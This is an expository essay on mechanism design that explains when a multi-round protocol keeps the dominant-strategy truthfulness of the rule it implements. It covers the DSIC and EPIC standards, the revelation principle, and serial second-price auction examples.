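# When a multi-round protocol keeps the dominant-strategy truthfulness of the mechanism it implements

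## Rules, protocols and two standards of truthfulness

Mechanism design is the branch of economics and game theory that studies collective decisions whose right answer depends on what the participants privately know. An auctioneer may want to sell a painting to whoever values it most, and a town may want a bridge only if its residents value it at more than it costs. In both cases, the bidders or residents may gain by misstating how much they value the item. The designer looks for a procedure, usually involving payments, under which they do not gain by doing so.

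For a large class of decisions, if all participants report once and at the same time, well-chosen payments can make honesty a dominant strategy, meaning that it is each participant's best choice whatever the others report. Many real procedures, however, run over several rounds of messages, sometimes because a complete report would be too long to send and sometimes because participants want to keep part of it to themselves. For example, Gao and Tang (2025) point out in *Private From Whom?* that sealed bids disclose every bidder's value to the auctioneer, while an ascending auction stops when the last rival drops out and so leaves the winner's value undisclosed. But participants who speak late can react to what they saw earlier, so the same decisions and payments may no longer make honesty dominant. Whether they do depends on details of who sees what and when, which need exact definitions.

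### Types, rules and payments

There are $n$ participants and a set $Y$ of possible outcomes. Each participant $i$ has a type $t_i$, which is all of $i$'s private information that matters for the decision. In the sale of one item, a bidder's type is a single number, the most the bidder would pay. In a combinatorial auction, where bidders compete for bundles drawn from $m$ different items, the type is a list with a value for every bundle. With 20 items, that list has more than a million entries.

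A social choice function, or rule, $f$ assigns an outcome to every combination of types $(t_1, \dots, t_n)$. Payment functions $p_1, \dots, p_n$ add what each participant owes for every such combination. If $v_i(t_i, y)$ is the value that type $t_i$ places on outcome $y$, then the participant's utility is value minus payment:

$$u_i = v_i(t_i, y) - p_i .$$

If a payment is negative, the participant receives money. The framework in *Exponential Communication Separations between Notions of Selfishness* (Rubinstein, Saxena and colleagues, 2021) is the most convenient for comparing protocols. It adds transfers where this formula subtracts payments, so the two differ only in sign.

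In a direct mechanism all participants report a type, once and simultaneously, and the designer applies $f$ and the payments to the reports. Write $t_{-i}$ for the types of everyone except $i$. The rule with its payments is strategy-proof if, for every participant $i$ with any type $t_i$, every false report $r$, and all $t_{-i}$,

$$v_i(t_i, f(r, t_{-i})) - v_i(t_i, f(t_i, t_{-i})) \;\le\; p_i(r, t_{-i}) - p_i(t_i, t_{-i}).$$

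In words, a false report never increases value by more than it increases the payment. The inequality is weak, so other reports may do as well as the honest one.

For some rules, no payments make honest reporting optimal. Rubinstein and colleagues give the example of a rule that awards an item to the bidder who values it least. Suppose the only rival reports 5. A bidder can report 3, win and pay $p$, or report 8, lose and pay $q$. If the bidder's value is 3, honesty requires $3 - p \ge -q$, so $p - q$ is at most 3. If the value is 8, honesty requires $-q \ge 8 - p$, so $p - q$ is at least 8. No payments $p$ and $q$ satisfy both conditions.

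Rules that maximise the participants' total value always have suitable payments, known as Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) payments. Each participant pays

$$p_i(t) = h_i(t_{-i}) - \sum_{j \ne i} v_j(t_j, f(t)),$$

where $h_i$ can be any function of the others' reports. An honest participant's utility is then the total value of the chosen outcome minus a term that $i$ cannot influence. Since $f$ already picks the outcome with the highest total, a false report can only lower it. Apt and Estévez-Fernández (2018), in *Sequential mechanism design*, illustrate one version, the Clarke tax, with a public project that costs 300. Three players would share the cost equally and value the project at 60, 70 and 250. The total exceeds the cost, so the project goes ahead, and the first two players lose 40 and 30 on it. Without the third player the other two would have turned it down, so the third pays a tax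 of 70, exactly the loss that the decision imposes on the others, and still comes out 80 ahead.

### The sealed-bid second-price auction

With a single item for sale, the Clarke tax becomes the auction that William Vickrey analysed in 1961. Bidders submit sealed bids, and the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid.

Bidding one's value is a dominant strategy. Let $v$ be the bidder's value and $b$ the highest bid among the others. Whatever the bidder does, they either win, which yields $v - b$, or lose, which yields 0. If $v > b$, winning is better, and a bid of $v$ wins. If $v < b$, losing is better, and a bid of $v$ loses. If $v = b$, both yield 0. So a bid of $v$ always yields the larger of $v - b$ and 0, and no bid can yield more.

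The argument holds however the rivals chose their bids, whether honestly, by mistake or at random, as long as $b$ does not change with the bidder's own bid. A sealed-bid auction meets this condition because the rivals cannot see that bid and react to it.

In every strategy-proof rule, the others' reports fix a menu with one price for each bundle, and the participant receives a bundle that is best for them at those prices. Economists call this the taxation principle, and *Computational Efficiency Requires Simple Taxation* (Dobzinski, 2016) builds on it. Each bundle can have only one price because, if two reports led to the same bundle at different prices, a participant whose truthful report led to the higher price would gain by submitting the other report. In the second-price auction, the menu offers the item at price $b$, the highest competing bid, or nothing at price 0.

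### Protocols and strategies

A protocol is a way of carrying out a rule through messages, and its basic structure is a game tree. Each branching point belongs to one participant, the branches are the messages this participant can send there, and each end point carries an outcome and payments. To record what participants know when they send a message, the designer groups each participant's branching points into information sets, where two points are in the same set if the participant cannot tell them apart. The usual assumption of perfect recall means that participants never forget what they saw or did.

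The same game tree can describe two different auctions, depending only on how its points are grouped into information sets. Suppose two bidders each choose a whole-number bid from 0 to 10. Bidder 1 moves at the root of the tree, and bidder 2 moves at the eleven points below it. Each of the 121 end points specifies the winner and the price under the second-price rule. If all eleven of bidder 2's points form one information set, bidder 2 bids without knowing the first bid, and the tree describes the sealed-bid auction. If each point is its own information set, bidder 2 sees the first bid, and the tree describes a serial auction. The messages, outcomes and payments are the same in both auctions.

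A strategy specifies one message for every information set at which the participant might have to speak. In the sealed-bid auction, bidder 2 has eleven strategies, one for each bid. In the serial auction, a strategy must specify a reply to each of the eleven possible first bids, so bidder 2 has $11^{11}$ strategies, about 285 billion. Most of them are history-dependent replies, in which bidder 2's message varies with bidder 1's bid.

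To complete the protocol, the designer prescribes a strategy $S_i(t_i)$ for each type of each participant. In both auctions this is "bid your value", and in the serial one it means bidding one's value whatever the first bid was. If $G(s_1, \dots, s_n)$ denotes the outcome and payments that the strategies $s_1, \dots, s_n$ lead to, the protocol implements the rule with its payments when

$$G(S_1(t_1), \dots, S_n(t_n)) = (f(t), p(t)) \quad \text{for every combination of types } t .$$

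This condition constrains only what happens when everyone follows the prescribed strategies. A designer could add a message meaning "I take the item for nothing" to either auction and prescribe it to no type. The auction would still implement the second-price rule, although every bidder would want to send that message. To exclude such cases, Gao and Tang prune the tree by deleting every point that no combination of types reaches under the prescribed strategies. Dobzinski, Ron and Vondrak (2022), in *On the Hardness of Dominant Strategy Mechanism Design*, work with "minimal" mechanisms, which have no useless messages and no branching points at which every type of every speaker does the same thing.

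The communication cost of a protocol is the number of bits that participants exchange in the worst case. Choosing one of eleven bids takes four bits, so each of the two auctions uses eight. For a combinatorial auction with many items, a direct mechanism can require exponentially more bits than a protocol in which bidders disclose only what the decision requires.

### Two standards

A protocol is dominant-strategy incentive compatible (DSIC) if following the prescribed strategy is best for each participant against every strategy the others could play. It is ex post incentive compatible (EPIC) if following the prescribed strategy is best whatever the others' types are, provided they follow theirs too. Rubinstein and colleagues write both conditions in the same notation, which is shortened here. Let $U_i(a, b)$ be the utility of participant $i$, whose type is $t_i$, when $i$ plays strategy $a$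 and the others play $b$. Let $s_i^*$ be the prescribed strategy $S_i(t_i)$ and $d$ a deviation from it.

| Standard | Condition on participant $i$ | Must hold for every $t_i$, every deviation $d$ and |
|---|---|---|
| DSIC | $U_i(s_i^*, s_{-i}) \ge U_i(d, s_{-i})$ | all strategies $s_{-i}$ of the others |
| EPIC | $U_i(s_i^*, S_{-i}(t_{-i})) \ge U_i(d, S_{-i}(t_{-i}))$ | all types $t_{-i}$ of the others |

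The two standards differ only in what the other participants may do. Under either standard, participant $i$ can consider any deviation, including elaborate replies to earlier messages. Under DSIC, the others can also do anything, even if it makes no sense, whereas under EPIC they play $S_{-i}(t_{-i})$, the plans that the protocol prescribes for some combination of their types.

Neither condition contains a probability. That separates both from Bayesian incentive compatibility, a weaker standard under which following is best on average, given beliefs about the others' types. An EPIC participant who learned everyone's type in advance would still follow the prescription. What such a participant has to trust is that the others follow theirs or, in Dobzinski's phrase, that they are not playing "crazy" strategies. (A stricter standard than DSIC, obvious strategy-proofness, compares the worst result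 of following with the best result of deviating.)

Every DSIC protocol is EPIC, because the prescribed strategies are among those the others could play. The converse holds when there is one round and each message is the one the protocol prescribes for some type. In one round, a strategy is just a message. For any messages the others might send, there are types for which the protocol prescribes exactly those messages. When the others have those types and follow the protocol, participant $i$ faces the same messages and the same choices, so the EPIC condition for those types is the DSIC condition for those messages. In a direct mechanism, every message is the report of some type, so Rubinstein and colleagues conclude that it is EPIC if and only if it is DSIC.

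EPIC and DSIC are not equivalent without the proviso about messages. In the sealed-bid auction with bids and values from 0 to 10, suppose bidder 1 is told always to bid 10 and bidder 2 always to bid 0. Bidder 1 wins, pays nothing and cannot do better. Bidder 2 could win only by also bidding 10, and would then pay at least what the item is worth to them. The prescription is therefore EPIC. It is not DSIC, because if bidder 2 bid 8 and bidder 1 valued the item at 5, bidding 10 would leave bidder 1 with a loss of 3. EPIC does not rule out this loss because no type of bidder 2 bids 8. *Ex-Post Equilibrium and VCG Mechanisms* (2012) studies equilibria of this kind in one-shot auctions, including one found by Holzman and colleagues in which participants report zero for all allocations but one. These equilibria implement different rules from the one that honest reporting implements. Removing the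 messages that no type sends restores the equivalence, which in the example leaves each bidder with a single possible bid.

A second round can break the equivalence even when the protocol contains no useless message. In the serial auction, every bid that bidder 2 could send after any first bid is sent by some type. But the protocol prescribes only eleven of bidder 2's 285 billion strategies, those that bid the same amount regardless of the first bid. EPIC requires honesty to be optimal for bidder 1 only against these eleven, while DSIC requires it against all of them, including plans that reward or punish a particular first bid. Dobzinski uses one such plan to show that the serial auction is EPIC but not DSIC. The earlier proof does not carry over because $b$ can now change with bidder 1's bid.

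Rubinstein and colleagues point to the same weakness in a more general construction, where participants first run one protocol to find the outcome and then a separate one to find the payments. Splitting the work does no harm as long as the others follow their prescriptions, so the combined protocol is EPIC. But another participant could base their behavior in the second protocol on how you behaved in the first, and so change what you pay.

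Honesty can remain dominant in a protocol with more than one round. Dobzinski and colleagues note that it is dominant in a continuous ascending auction as well as in the sealed-bid one, but not in the serial version. According to Nagel and Saitto (2025), in *As-If Dominant Strategy Mechanisms*, DSIC often requires severe limits on what participants can observe of each other's earlier moves. Because transparency can make behaviour more predictable in other ways, they propose an intermediate standard, under which a strategy must be dominant when the other participants are restricted to behaving as if the mechanism were static. In the serial auction, that restriction leaves bidder 2 with the eleven constant bids, and honesty meets the standard.

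### Why private values matter

All of this assumes private values, meaning that how much participant $i$ values an outcome depends only on $t_i$. Values are interdependent when a participant's value also depends on what others know, as when one bidder for an oil field has seen a geological survey that the others have not.

The one-round equivalence depends on the assumption of private values. The proof replaced a person who sends a strange message with an honest person of another type. With private values, this substitution doesn't change participant $i$'s utility, because the other person affects it only through their message. With interdependent values, the other person's true type also affects $i$'s utility.

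Suppose two bidders have signals $t_1$ and $t_2$ between 0 and 1, and each values the item at their own signal plus half the other's. Both report their signals, the higher report wins, and the winner pays one and a half times the loser's report, which is what the item would be worth to the winner at the lowest signal that still wins. If bidder $j$ reports honestly, bidder $i$'s profit from winning is $t_i + \tfrac{1}{2}t_j - \tfrac{3}{2}t_j = t_i - t_j$, which is positive exactly when $i$ has the higher signal. Honesty is therefore EPIC. Now suppose bidder 1 has a signal of 0.5, and bidder 2 has a signal of 0 but reports 0.4. If bidder 1 reports honestly, they win and pay 0.6 for an item worth 0.5. They would do better to report something below 0.4 and lose, so honesty is not dominant, even though both bidders report only once and at the same time.

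Chung and Ely (2019), in *Efficient and Dominance Solvable Auctions with Interdependent Valuations*, observe that when values are interdependent, no efficient mechanism gives participants dominant strategies in general. The generalised VCG mechanism makes truth-telling only an ex post equilibrium, usually one of very many, most of them inefficient. They recover part of the lost robustness by showing that, with two bidders and a standard condition on how values respond to signals, only the efficient equilibrium survives repeated elimination of weakly dominated strategies. With more bidders, this requires a stronger condition. A multi-round protocol can lose dominant-strategy truthfulness only if the direct mechanism has it, and Rubinstein and colleagues, Dobzinski and colleagues, and Gao and Tang all assume private values.

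### Other uses of "dominant" and "truthful"

Writers do not agree on these words, and some apparent contradictions between papers are only differences of definition.

Apt and Estévez-Fernández let players announce their types one after another, so that each player's strategy can depend on the announcements so far. They call a strategy dominant if it does at least as well as any other announcement for every fixed combination of the others' types. Later players' announcements are the same on both sides of their inequality, so the comparison excludes any reaction to what a player announces. It follows almost by definition that a rule is strategy-proof if and only if truth-telling is dominant in the sequential version, and they omit the proof as immediate. Honesty in the serial second-price auction is dominant by their definition but not by the DSIC condition. In the terms used here, EPIC is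 the property that survives in their sequential setting.

In algorithmic mechanism design, the branch of computer science that studies mechanisms under limits on computation and communication, the meaning of "truthful" varies. Dobzinski writes that the field usually defines it by dominant strategies, but he uses it for ex post equilibrium, which he considers more appropriate for mechanisms with several rounds. In *Communication Separations for Truthful Auctions*, Ron, Thomas and colleagues (2024) call a mechanism truthful whenever its underlying rule is strategy-proof, whatever protocol carries it out, and say that most of the field does the same. For a protocol, this is equivalent to EPIC. Dobzinski and colleagues concede in a footnote that some papers are less explicit about the distinction than they should be.

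The looser usage is harmless in impossibility results. Every DSIC protocol is EPIC, so a proof that no EPIC protocol can do something with little communication also applies to DSIC protocols. For positive results, a reader has to check which standard is meant, because in a multi-round auction that its designers call truthful, an honest bidder may lose money to a rival who reacts to what the bidder has said.

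## The revelation principle: from a protocol to a one-shot mechanism

Much of mechanism design studies only direct mechanisms, which ask everyone for a complete type at once, though few real procedures do this. The revelation principle justifies this restriction. In its dominant-strategy version, if a DSIC protocol implements a rule with certain payments, then the rule with those payments is strategy-proof. A direct mechanism can therefore achieve in one round of honest reports whatever a DSIC protocol achieves over many rounds.

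### Proof by simulation

A trusted centre can run any DSIC protocol on the participants' behalf. It first asks all participants for their types, privately and at the same time. It then runs the protocol, playing for each participant the strategy prescribed for the reported type, and announces the outcome and payments at the end point it reaches. Since the protocol implements the rule, these are the outcome and payments that $f$ and the payment functions assign to the reported types, so the centre is running the direct mechanism.

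Now suppose that participant $i$ has type $t_i$ and that the others report $t_{-i}$, truthfully or not. An honest report makes the centre play $S_i(t_i)$ on $i$'s behalf, and a false report $r$ makes it play $S_i(r)$. But $i$ could have played $S_i(r)$ in the original protocol too. Because $S_i(t_i)$ is dominant there,

$$U_i(S_i(t_i), S_{-i}(t_{-i})) \ge U_i(S_i(r), S_{-i}(t_{-i})),$$

and this is the condition for strategy-proofness. Myerson (2007), in *Perspectives on Mechanism Design in Economic Theory*, explains the same step for Bayesian equilibrium by comparing a lie to the centre with a lie to oneself. If a strategy was already optimal, "nobody can gain by lying to himself" about which strategy to play.

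The proof uses dominance only in the displayed inequality. DSIC makes $S_i(t_i)$ best against every strategy of the others, but the inequality needs this only against $S_{-i}(t_{-i})$, the strategies that the protocol prescribes for some combination of the others' types. EPIC guarantees exactly this, so with private values an EPIC protocol already yields a DSIC direct mechanism.

It may seem odd that the conclusion is stronger than the assumption. The reason is that the simulation removes every opposing strategy that matches no type. In the serial auction, bidder 2 could reward or punish particular first bids. When the centre runs the auction, bidder 2 can only name a value from 0 to 10, and the centre bids that value whatever the first bid was. Eleven strategies remain. Honesty was already optimal for bidder 1 against each of them, and the result is the sealed-bid auction. Bidder 2 can still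 lie, but only by imitating an honest bidder with another value. (With interdependent values, the simulation yields only an EPIC direct mechanism.)

Leonid Hurwicz, who introduced incentive compatibility, already included this strengthening in his 1972 definition. He essentially required honest reports to form a Nash equilibrium, in which each report is best given the others' reports. Maskin and Sjostrom (2002) point out in a footnote in *Implementation Theory* that this requirement makes honesty a dominant strategy when participants report only their own characteristics.

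The proof also relies on the fact that a dominant strategy stays dominant when the designer removes some of the other players' strategies. Sen (2021), in *Implementation in Undominated Strategies via Bounded Mechanisms*, calls this the critical feature behind the principle and explains that undominated strategies lack it. A strategy is undominated if no alternative does at least as well against everything and better against something. If a strategy beats some alternative against only one opposing message, it can become dominated when the designer deletes that message. Sen cites an example from Jackson (1992) in which the rule always selects whichever of two alternatives player 1 likes less. In the direct mechanism, lying is a dominant strategy for player 1. Yet a mechanism with infinitely many messages implements the rule in undominated strategies, so the revelation principle does not hold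 for implementation in undominated strategies.

### Origins

Gibbard (1973), in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, set out to prove that every significant voting system without an element of chance is open to strategic voting. He derived this from a more general theorem about game forms, which are games without utilities attached to the outcomes. Only a trivial game form, he showed, guarantees every player a dominant strategy whatever their utilities. To connect the two, let $\sigma_k$ assign a strategy in the game form $g$ to each preference ordering that voter $k$ might have. In the notation of Vlek, in *Allan Gibbard*, a set of lecture slides, the voting scheme is then

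$$v(P_1, \dots, P_n) = g(\sigma_1(P_1), \dots, \sigma_n(P_n)).$$

This is the simulation, with $\sigma_k$ in the place of $S_k$. Maskin and Sjostrom credit Gibbard with the first statement of the revelation principle.

Dasgupta, Hammond and Maskin (1979), in *The Implementation of Social Choice Rules*, state the dominant-strategy version as a theorem and prove it by the same composition. In their model each participant sends a single signal, but a multi-round protocol fits the model if each signal stands for a complete strategy. Myerson recalls that several economists, himself included, found the principle independently in these years, building on Gibbard and on Robert Aumann's 1974 work. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Mechanism Design Theory* (2007), the scientific background to that year's economics prize, Myerson's version is the most general. It also covers hidden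 actions and mechanisms with several stages.

### One direction only

The revelation principle turns a DSIC protocol into a DSIC direct mechanism, but it does not guarantee that every protocol for a strategy-proof rule is DSIC. The rule's direct mechanism always is, while many other protocols can implement the rule with the same payments and not be DSIC, as the serial auction does. Having several rounds lets opponents use strategies that the simulation removed, and the proof does not show that honesty is best against those strategies.

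This matters for how economists use the principle. The Royal Swedish Academy describes the usual method as finding the best direct mechanism and then "translating back" to something more realistic. The principle guarantees that the search among direct mechanisms misses nothing. It does not guarantee that the realistic version keeps dominance, so a designer who adds rounds has to check that separately. (Obvious strategy-proofness, which depends on the order of moves, has its own "gradual" revelation principle, whose standard form is a protocol with several rounds.)

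### Proving that no protocol works

The one direction that holds lets researchers prove impossibility by checking a set of inequalities instead of searching through all possible game trees. If no payments make the direct mechanism strategy-proof, then no DSIC or EPIC protocol implements the rule.

Suppose an auction with many rounds and secret messages awards an item to the bidder who values it least. If the auction were EPIC, a centre could simulate it and obtain a strategy-proof direct mechanism. But the example from Rubinstein and colleagues has already shown that no payments make this allocation rule strategy-proof. The auction therefore cannot be EPIC, whatever its detailed rules.

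The same reasoning excludes a whole class of rules. Fix the others' reports, and let $q(t)$ be the quantity that a participant receives after reporting $t$ and $p(t)$ the payment. If a unit is worth $t$ to type $t$, strategy-proofness requires

$$t\,q(t) - p(t) \ge t\,q(r) - p(r) \quad\text{and}\quad r\,q(r) - p(r) \ge r\,q(t) - p(t).$$

Adding the two inequalities cancels the payments and leaves $(t - r)(q(t) - q(r)) \ge 0$, so a participant with a higher value never receives less. A rule that awards the item to the second-highest bidder violates this, because against rivals with values of 3 and 8, a bidder would win with a value of 5 but lose with a value of 9.

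The principle also limits what bargaining can achieve. *A Revelation Principle for Dominant Strategy Implementation* (Schwartz and Wen, 2008) considers a buyer and a seller who each know only their own value for an item and who receive no money from outside. The best dominant-strategy mechanism is a fixed price, at which the two trade if both want to. When both values are uniformly distributed, the gains are 11% less than under the best Bayesian mechanism. The paper's result is for direct mechanisms, but by the revelation principle no EPIC sequence of offers and counteroffers can do better under the same constraints.

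### What the translation discards

A direct mechanism keeps only the protocol's outcome and payments for each combination of types. It leaves out the order of moves and who saw which message. The sealed-bid and serial auctions have the same direct mechanism, so the principle cannot be used to distinguish them, although only the sealed-bid auction is DSIC.

Myerson's mediator communicates with each person separately and confidentially, and one of his examples shows why. An item is worth \$0 or \$80 to its seller and \$100 or \$20 to a buyer, with each value equally likely. If the seller reports \$0 and the buyer reports \$100, they trade at \$50. If they report \$0 and \$20, they trade with probability 5/6 at \$20, and if they report \$80 and \$100, they trade with probability 5/6 at \$80. Otherwise they do not trade. A seller who values the item at \$0 expects to gain \$33.33 from reporting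 either \$0 or \$80, so honesty is optimal. But if this seller first learned that the buyer had reported \$100, reporting \$0 would yield \$50, while reporting \$80 would yield an expected \$66.67.

In this example, honesty is best only on average, so an agent who sees the other report may do better by lying. Under a strategy-proof rule, an honest report is best against every combination of reports, so those who report last gain nothing from what they have seen. But honesty may no longer be best for those who report early, because others can base their own messages on what they hear.

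The translation also loses any saving in communication, and that saving can be exponential. This does not matter for a proof, and the Royal Swedish Academy stresses that theorists do not intend direct mechanisms to describe real institutions.

### Untruthful equilibria

The simulation preserves the protocol equilibrium in which everyone follows the prescribed strategies. The direct mechanism can also have other equilibria, in which participants lie and the outcome is wrong.

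This can happen even with dominant strategies. In the sealed-bid auction with whole-number bids, suppose ties go to bidder 2, who values the item at 5. Bids of 4 and 5 by bidder 2 lead to different results only if bidder 1 bids 5. In that case, bidder 2 wins at a price of 5 by bidding 5 and loses by bidding 4, gaining nothing either way. Both bids are therefore dominant, but when bidder 1 bids 5, the lower bid gives bidder 1 the item and reduces the seller's revenue from 5 to 4.

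*Dominant Strategy Implementation in Economic Environments* (Mizukami and Wakayama, 2006) shows that a strategy-proof rule avoids the problem exactly when any change in one person's report that leaves that person equally well off, whatever the others report, also leaves the outcome unchanged. This condition holds if nobody is ever indifferent between two outcomes, a case that Dasgupta and colleagues had already settled.

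If a rule fails the condition, an indirect mechanism can sometimes help. In an example from Mizukami and Wakayama, two people hold two goods, and each person has one of two types. The rule prescribes a swap if both have their first type and otherwise leaves them with what they own. Person 1's first type wants the swap, but person 2's first type is indifferent to it and so loses nothing by claiming to be the second type, which cancels the swap. The indirect mechanism fixes this by giving person 1 an extra message that no type is supposed to send. If person 1 sends it and person 2 claims the second type, the result is a different trade, which person 2's first type dislikes and second type does not mind. Because person 2's first type can now lose by claiming the second type, doing so is no longer a dominant strategy.

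The extra message keeps the lie from being dominant, even though nobody is expected to send it. The simulation deletes the message, so the lie becomes dominant again. Krumke and Thielen prove in *Strong Implementation of Social Choice Functions in Dominant Strategies* that, at least with finitely many types, if any mechanism produces the right outcome in all its dominant-strategy equilibria, then some direct mechanism with extra messages does too. A designer therefore needs to consider only mechanisms of this kind.

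Researchers disagree about how much this matters. Dasgupta and colleagues think it is reasonable to assume that people will tell the truth when truth-telling is one of several dominant strategies. Mizukami and Wakayama reply that indifferent people have no reason to choose the truth, and they cite experiments in which some chose spitefully.

The difficulty is larger under Bayesian equilibrium, where a lie can be optimal simply because others are expected to lie. Whitmeyer's *Principal Revelations of the Revelation Principle* (2026) characterises when a designer can ignore this difficulty. The designer chooses among mechanisms with simultaneous messages and judges each by the set of payoffs its equilibria could yield. The designer can restrict the choice to truthful direct mechanisms without loss in every environment if and only if the designer always assumes that the best equilibrium will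 occur. The "if" part is the classical revelation principle. The converse is new and holds even if the designer considers only environments with private values and independent types.

The idea behind the proof is visible in an example with two agents, each with two equally likely types. A direct mechanism asks for both types, and each agent wants to be honest exactly when the other is. Suppose the designer receives 10 if both are honest and 2 in every other equilibrium, including the one in which both lie. Whitmeyer then adds a third message, C, with these payoffs for each agent:

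| Agent's own message | Other agent is honest | Other agent lies | Other agent sends C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest report | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Lie | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| C | −½ | 1 | −½ |

Sending C is always better than lying, so neither agent lies. Once lying is ruled out, honesty is better than C. Both agents are therefore honest in the only equilibrium, and the designer receives 10 for certain. No direct mechanism can guarantee 10. To yield 10 at all, it must produce a different outcome for each combination of types, which requires both of the reports available to each agent. It is then the original mechanism, perhaps with the reports relabelled, and still has the equilibria that yield 2. A designer who gives those equilibria any weight will prefer the mechanism with three messages.

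The result changes if the mechanism can use payments. Whitmeyer shows that, with private values, independent types and unrestricted payments, a direct mechanism whose only equilibrium is honest can come arbitrarily close to any payoff that a mechanism achieves in equilibrium. The method adds payments that average zero for every report when the others are honest, but that eliminate any equilibrium in which they are not. Honesty remains optimal on average, but not against every combination of the others' reports. If the original rule is strategy-proof, large payments of this kind can remove the untruthful equilibria but also stop honesty from being a dominant strategy.

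## How replies to earlier messages destroy dominance

The revelation principle replaces a protocol with a direct mechanism in which participants cannot react to each other's messages. Even a two-bidder auction shows how much such reactions can harm an honest participant.

### The serial second-price auction

In this version of the serial auction, Alice and Bob each value the item at a whole number from 1 to 10, and Bob sees Alice's bid before he makes his own. Alice's value is 8.

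Rubinstein and colleagues consider a Bob who says 1 whatever Alice bids, except that he says 9 if she bids 8. Her possible bids then have these results:

| Alice's bid | Bob's reply | Result | Alice's utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 (honest) | 9 | Bob wins and pays 8 | 0 |
| 9 | 1 | Alice wins and pays 1 | 8 − 1 = 7 |
| 2 to 7, or 10 | 1 | Alice wins and pays 1 | 7 |
| 1 | 1 | Tie at a price of 1 | 7 if she wins the tie, otherwise 0 |

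If Alice bids honestly, she has to beat a bid of 9 and earns nothing. If she bids 9 instead, she only has to beat a bid of 1, and she earns 7.

No type of Bob would follow this plan if he were honest, because an honest Bob gives the same number in reply to every bid. The plan replies to Alice's honest bid as a Bob who values the item at 9 would, and to every other bid as a Bob who values it at 1 would. In the direct mechanism, Bob's report cannot depend on Alice's, so strategy-proofness does not cover this case.

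The same problem arises for any value from 2 to 10, not just 8. Bob can answer Alice's honest bid with a 10 and every other bid with a 1, so she does better to lie. He can single out any other bid in the same way, so she has no dominant strategy at these values. Honesty is safe only if she values the item at 1, because she can then never earn more than 0.

Replies to an earlier bid can make truthful bidding suboptimal by changing only the price. Dobzinski and colleagues describe a serial auction with any number of bidders, in which everyone after the first bids 0 unless the first bids 10, in which case they bid 9. A first bidder who values the item at 10 wins by bidding either 10 or 11, but pays 9 after the truthful bid and 0 after a bid of 11, so overbidding raises the bidder's profit from 1 to 10.

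Online platforms run auctions much like these when they let people bid whenever they like over several days. Nagel and Saitto point out that such a second-price auction keeps its dominant strategies only if the platform discloses nothing about earlier bids to later bidders. eBay discloses everything about earlier bids except the amount of the current highest bid, so bidding truthfully on eBay is not a dominant strategy.

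### Splicing two continuations

The auction is one case of a construction that works in any protocol where the others see what Alice sends. Take a point $u$ at which she speaks. Suppose the protocol prescribes the message $x$ to her true type and a different message $y$ to another of her types. Let $b$ and $c$ be two ways for the other participants to play, both of which allow the protocol to reach $u$. If Alice follows her prescription and the others play $b$, her utility is $L$. If she imitates the other type and the others play $c$, it is $H$. Now let the others play the strategy

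$$s(h) = \begin{cases} c(h) & \text{at every point } h \text{ that follows } y \text{ at } u, \\ b(h) & \text{at every other point } h. \end{cases}$$

Honesty is not dominant if Bob can reply to Alice's messages in a way that leaves her worse off for being honest than for deviating. Suppose Alice values the item at 8 in a second-price auction, and Bob hears her opening bid before he bids. He plans to bid 9 if she opens with 8, and 1 if she opens with 9. If Alice honestly bids 8, she loses and gets 0. If she bids 9, she wins, pays 1 and gets 7.

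*Impossibilities for Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms* (Ron, 2023) gives the construction in this general form, for any number of participants. The others need not confer while the protocol runs, because each has seen Alice's message and carries out their own part of $s$. The construction also works when everyone sends only messages that the protocol prescribes to some type, so removing unused messages from the protocol does not restore dominance.

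The splice fails if the others cannot tell $x$ from $y$. They then have to reply to both in the same way, so the formula for $s$ no longer describes a strategy.

Splicing also gives a test for protocols with payments. Suppose Alice can reach the same outcome by two different messages, at a price of 3 after one and 5 after the other. In a pruned protocol, some combination of types leads to each result, so the others can splice their play to make the price 3 after the first message and 5 after the second. The type that should send the second message would then save 2 by sending the first. Dobzinski and colleagues conclude that if Alice can reach an outcome through two different messages at the same point in a DSIC protocol, that outcome must always cost her the same from there on. The price may depend on what the others have already said or say at the same moment, but not on anything they say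 later.

The serial auction fails this test because Alice can win after bidding 8 or 9, and in both cases Bob's later bid sets the price. An ascending auction passes because a bidder who drops out can no longer win. Winning is therefore possible only after the message "stay in", so the other bidders have nothing to splice, even though the winning price can vary. A bidder can lose after either message but always pays nothing in that case.

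### How much Bob has to learn

Dominance can fail even if Bob does not see Alice's exact bid. Suppose the auctioneer runs the sealed-bid auction but first tells Bob whether Alice bid 8. Bob now has 100 possible plans instead of 10, and one of the new ones is to bid 9 if she did and 1 if she did not.

In a large class of protocols, only disclosures of this kind can stop truth-telling from being dominant. Wang and Zheng (2025), in *On the Dominance of Truth-telling in Gradual Mechanisms*, study protocols in which each message narrows down the set of types the sender might have. They show that a designer can turn any such protocol back into the direct mechanism with three operations: asking participants for more detail at the end, merging two successive messages of a participant who learns nothing in between, and hiding from a participant something the protocol would have disclosed. The first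 two never affect whether truth-telling is dominant. When the rule is strategy-proof, the protocol is therefore DSIC exactly when none of the disclosures the designer has to undo stops truth-telling from being dominant for anyone.

Wang and Zheng prove that, for the protocols they study, DSIC is equivalent to a condition they call reaction-proofness. This condition requires that changing only the message a participant sends immediately after learning something cannot make another participant regret being honest. Checking a disclosure therefore does not require considering every elaborate plan it makes possible.

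Rubinstein and colleagues suggest, informally, that a harmful reply exists if Bob learns something about Alice's type and has one response that gives her high utility and another that gives her low utility. The first condition fails in a sealed-bid auction, where Bob bids without learning anything about Alice's type.

Honesty can remain dominant even when a later player sees an earlier message and can change the sender's payoff by replying to it. Ron draws the tree of a small serial second-price auction in which both bidders have a value of 1 or 2 and the second bidder wins ties. The second bidder has only two types but four plans, since the second bidder can also copy the first bid or bid the opposite. If the first bidder has a value of 2 and bids 2, the second bidder's reply determines whether the first bidder earns 1 or 0. Honesty is still dominant, because a bid of 1 always loses, so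 no reply can reward underbidding, and a first bidder with a value of 1 gains nothing from winning at a price of at least 1. If the first bidder wins ties instead, honesty is no longer dominant. Against a second bidder who copies, a first bidder with a value of 2 wins at 2 and earns 0 by bidding honestly, but wins at 1 and earns 1 by bidding 1. Dominance therefore depends on whether the best result after a false message can exceed the worst result after the honest one.

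*The Hardness of Dominant Strategy Mechanism Design, Revisited* (Qiu, 2026) uses the term "contingent" strategies in describing two ways a designer can protect honesty. The designer can ensure that Alice's honest strategy gets her a good enough result even if Bob replies in the way that is worst for her, as in the tiny auction where the second bidder wins ties. Or the designer can make Bob commit before he learns which message Alice sent, as in a sealed-bid auction. Both protections limit how far later messages can adapt to earlier ones.

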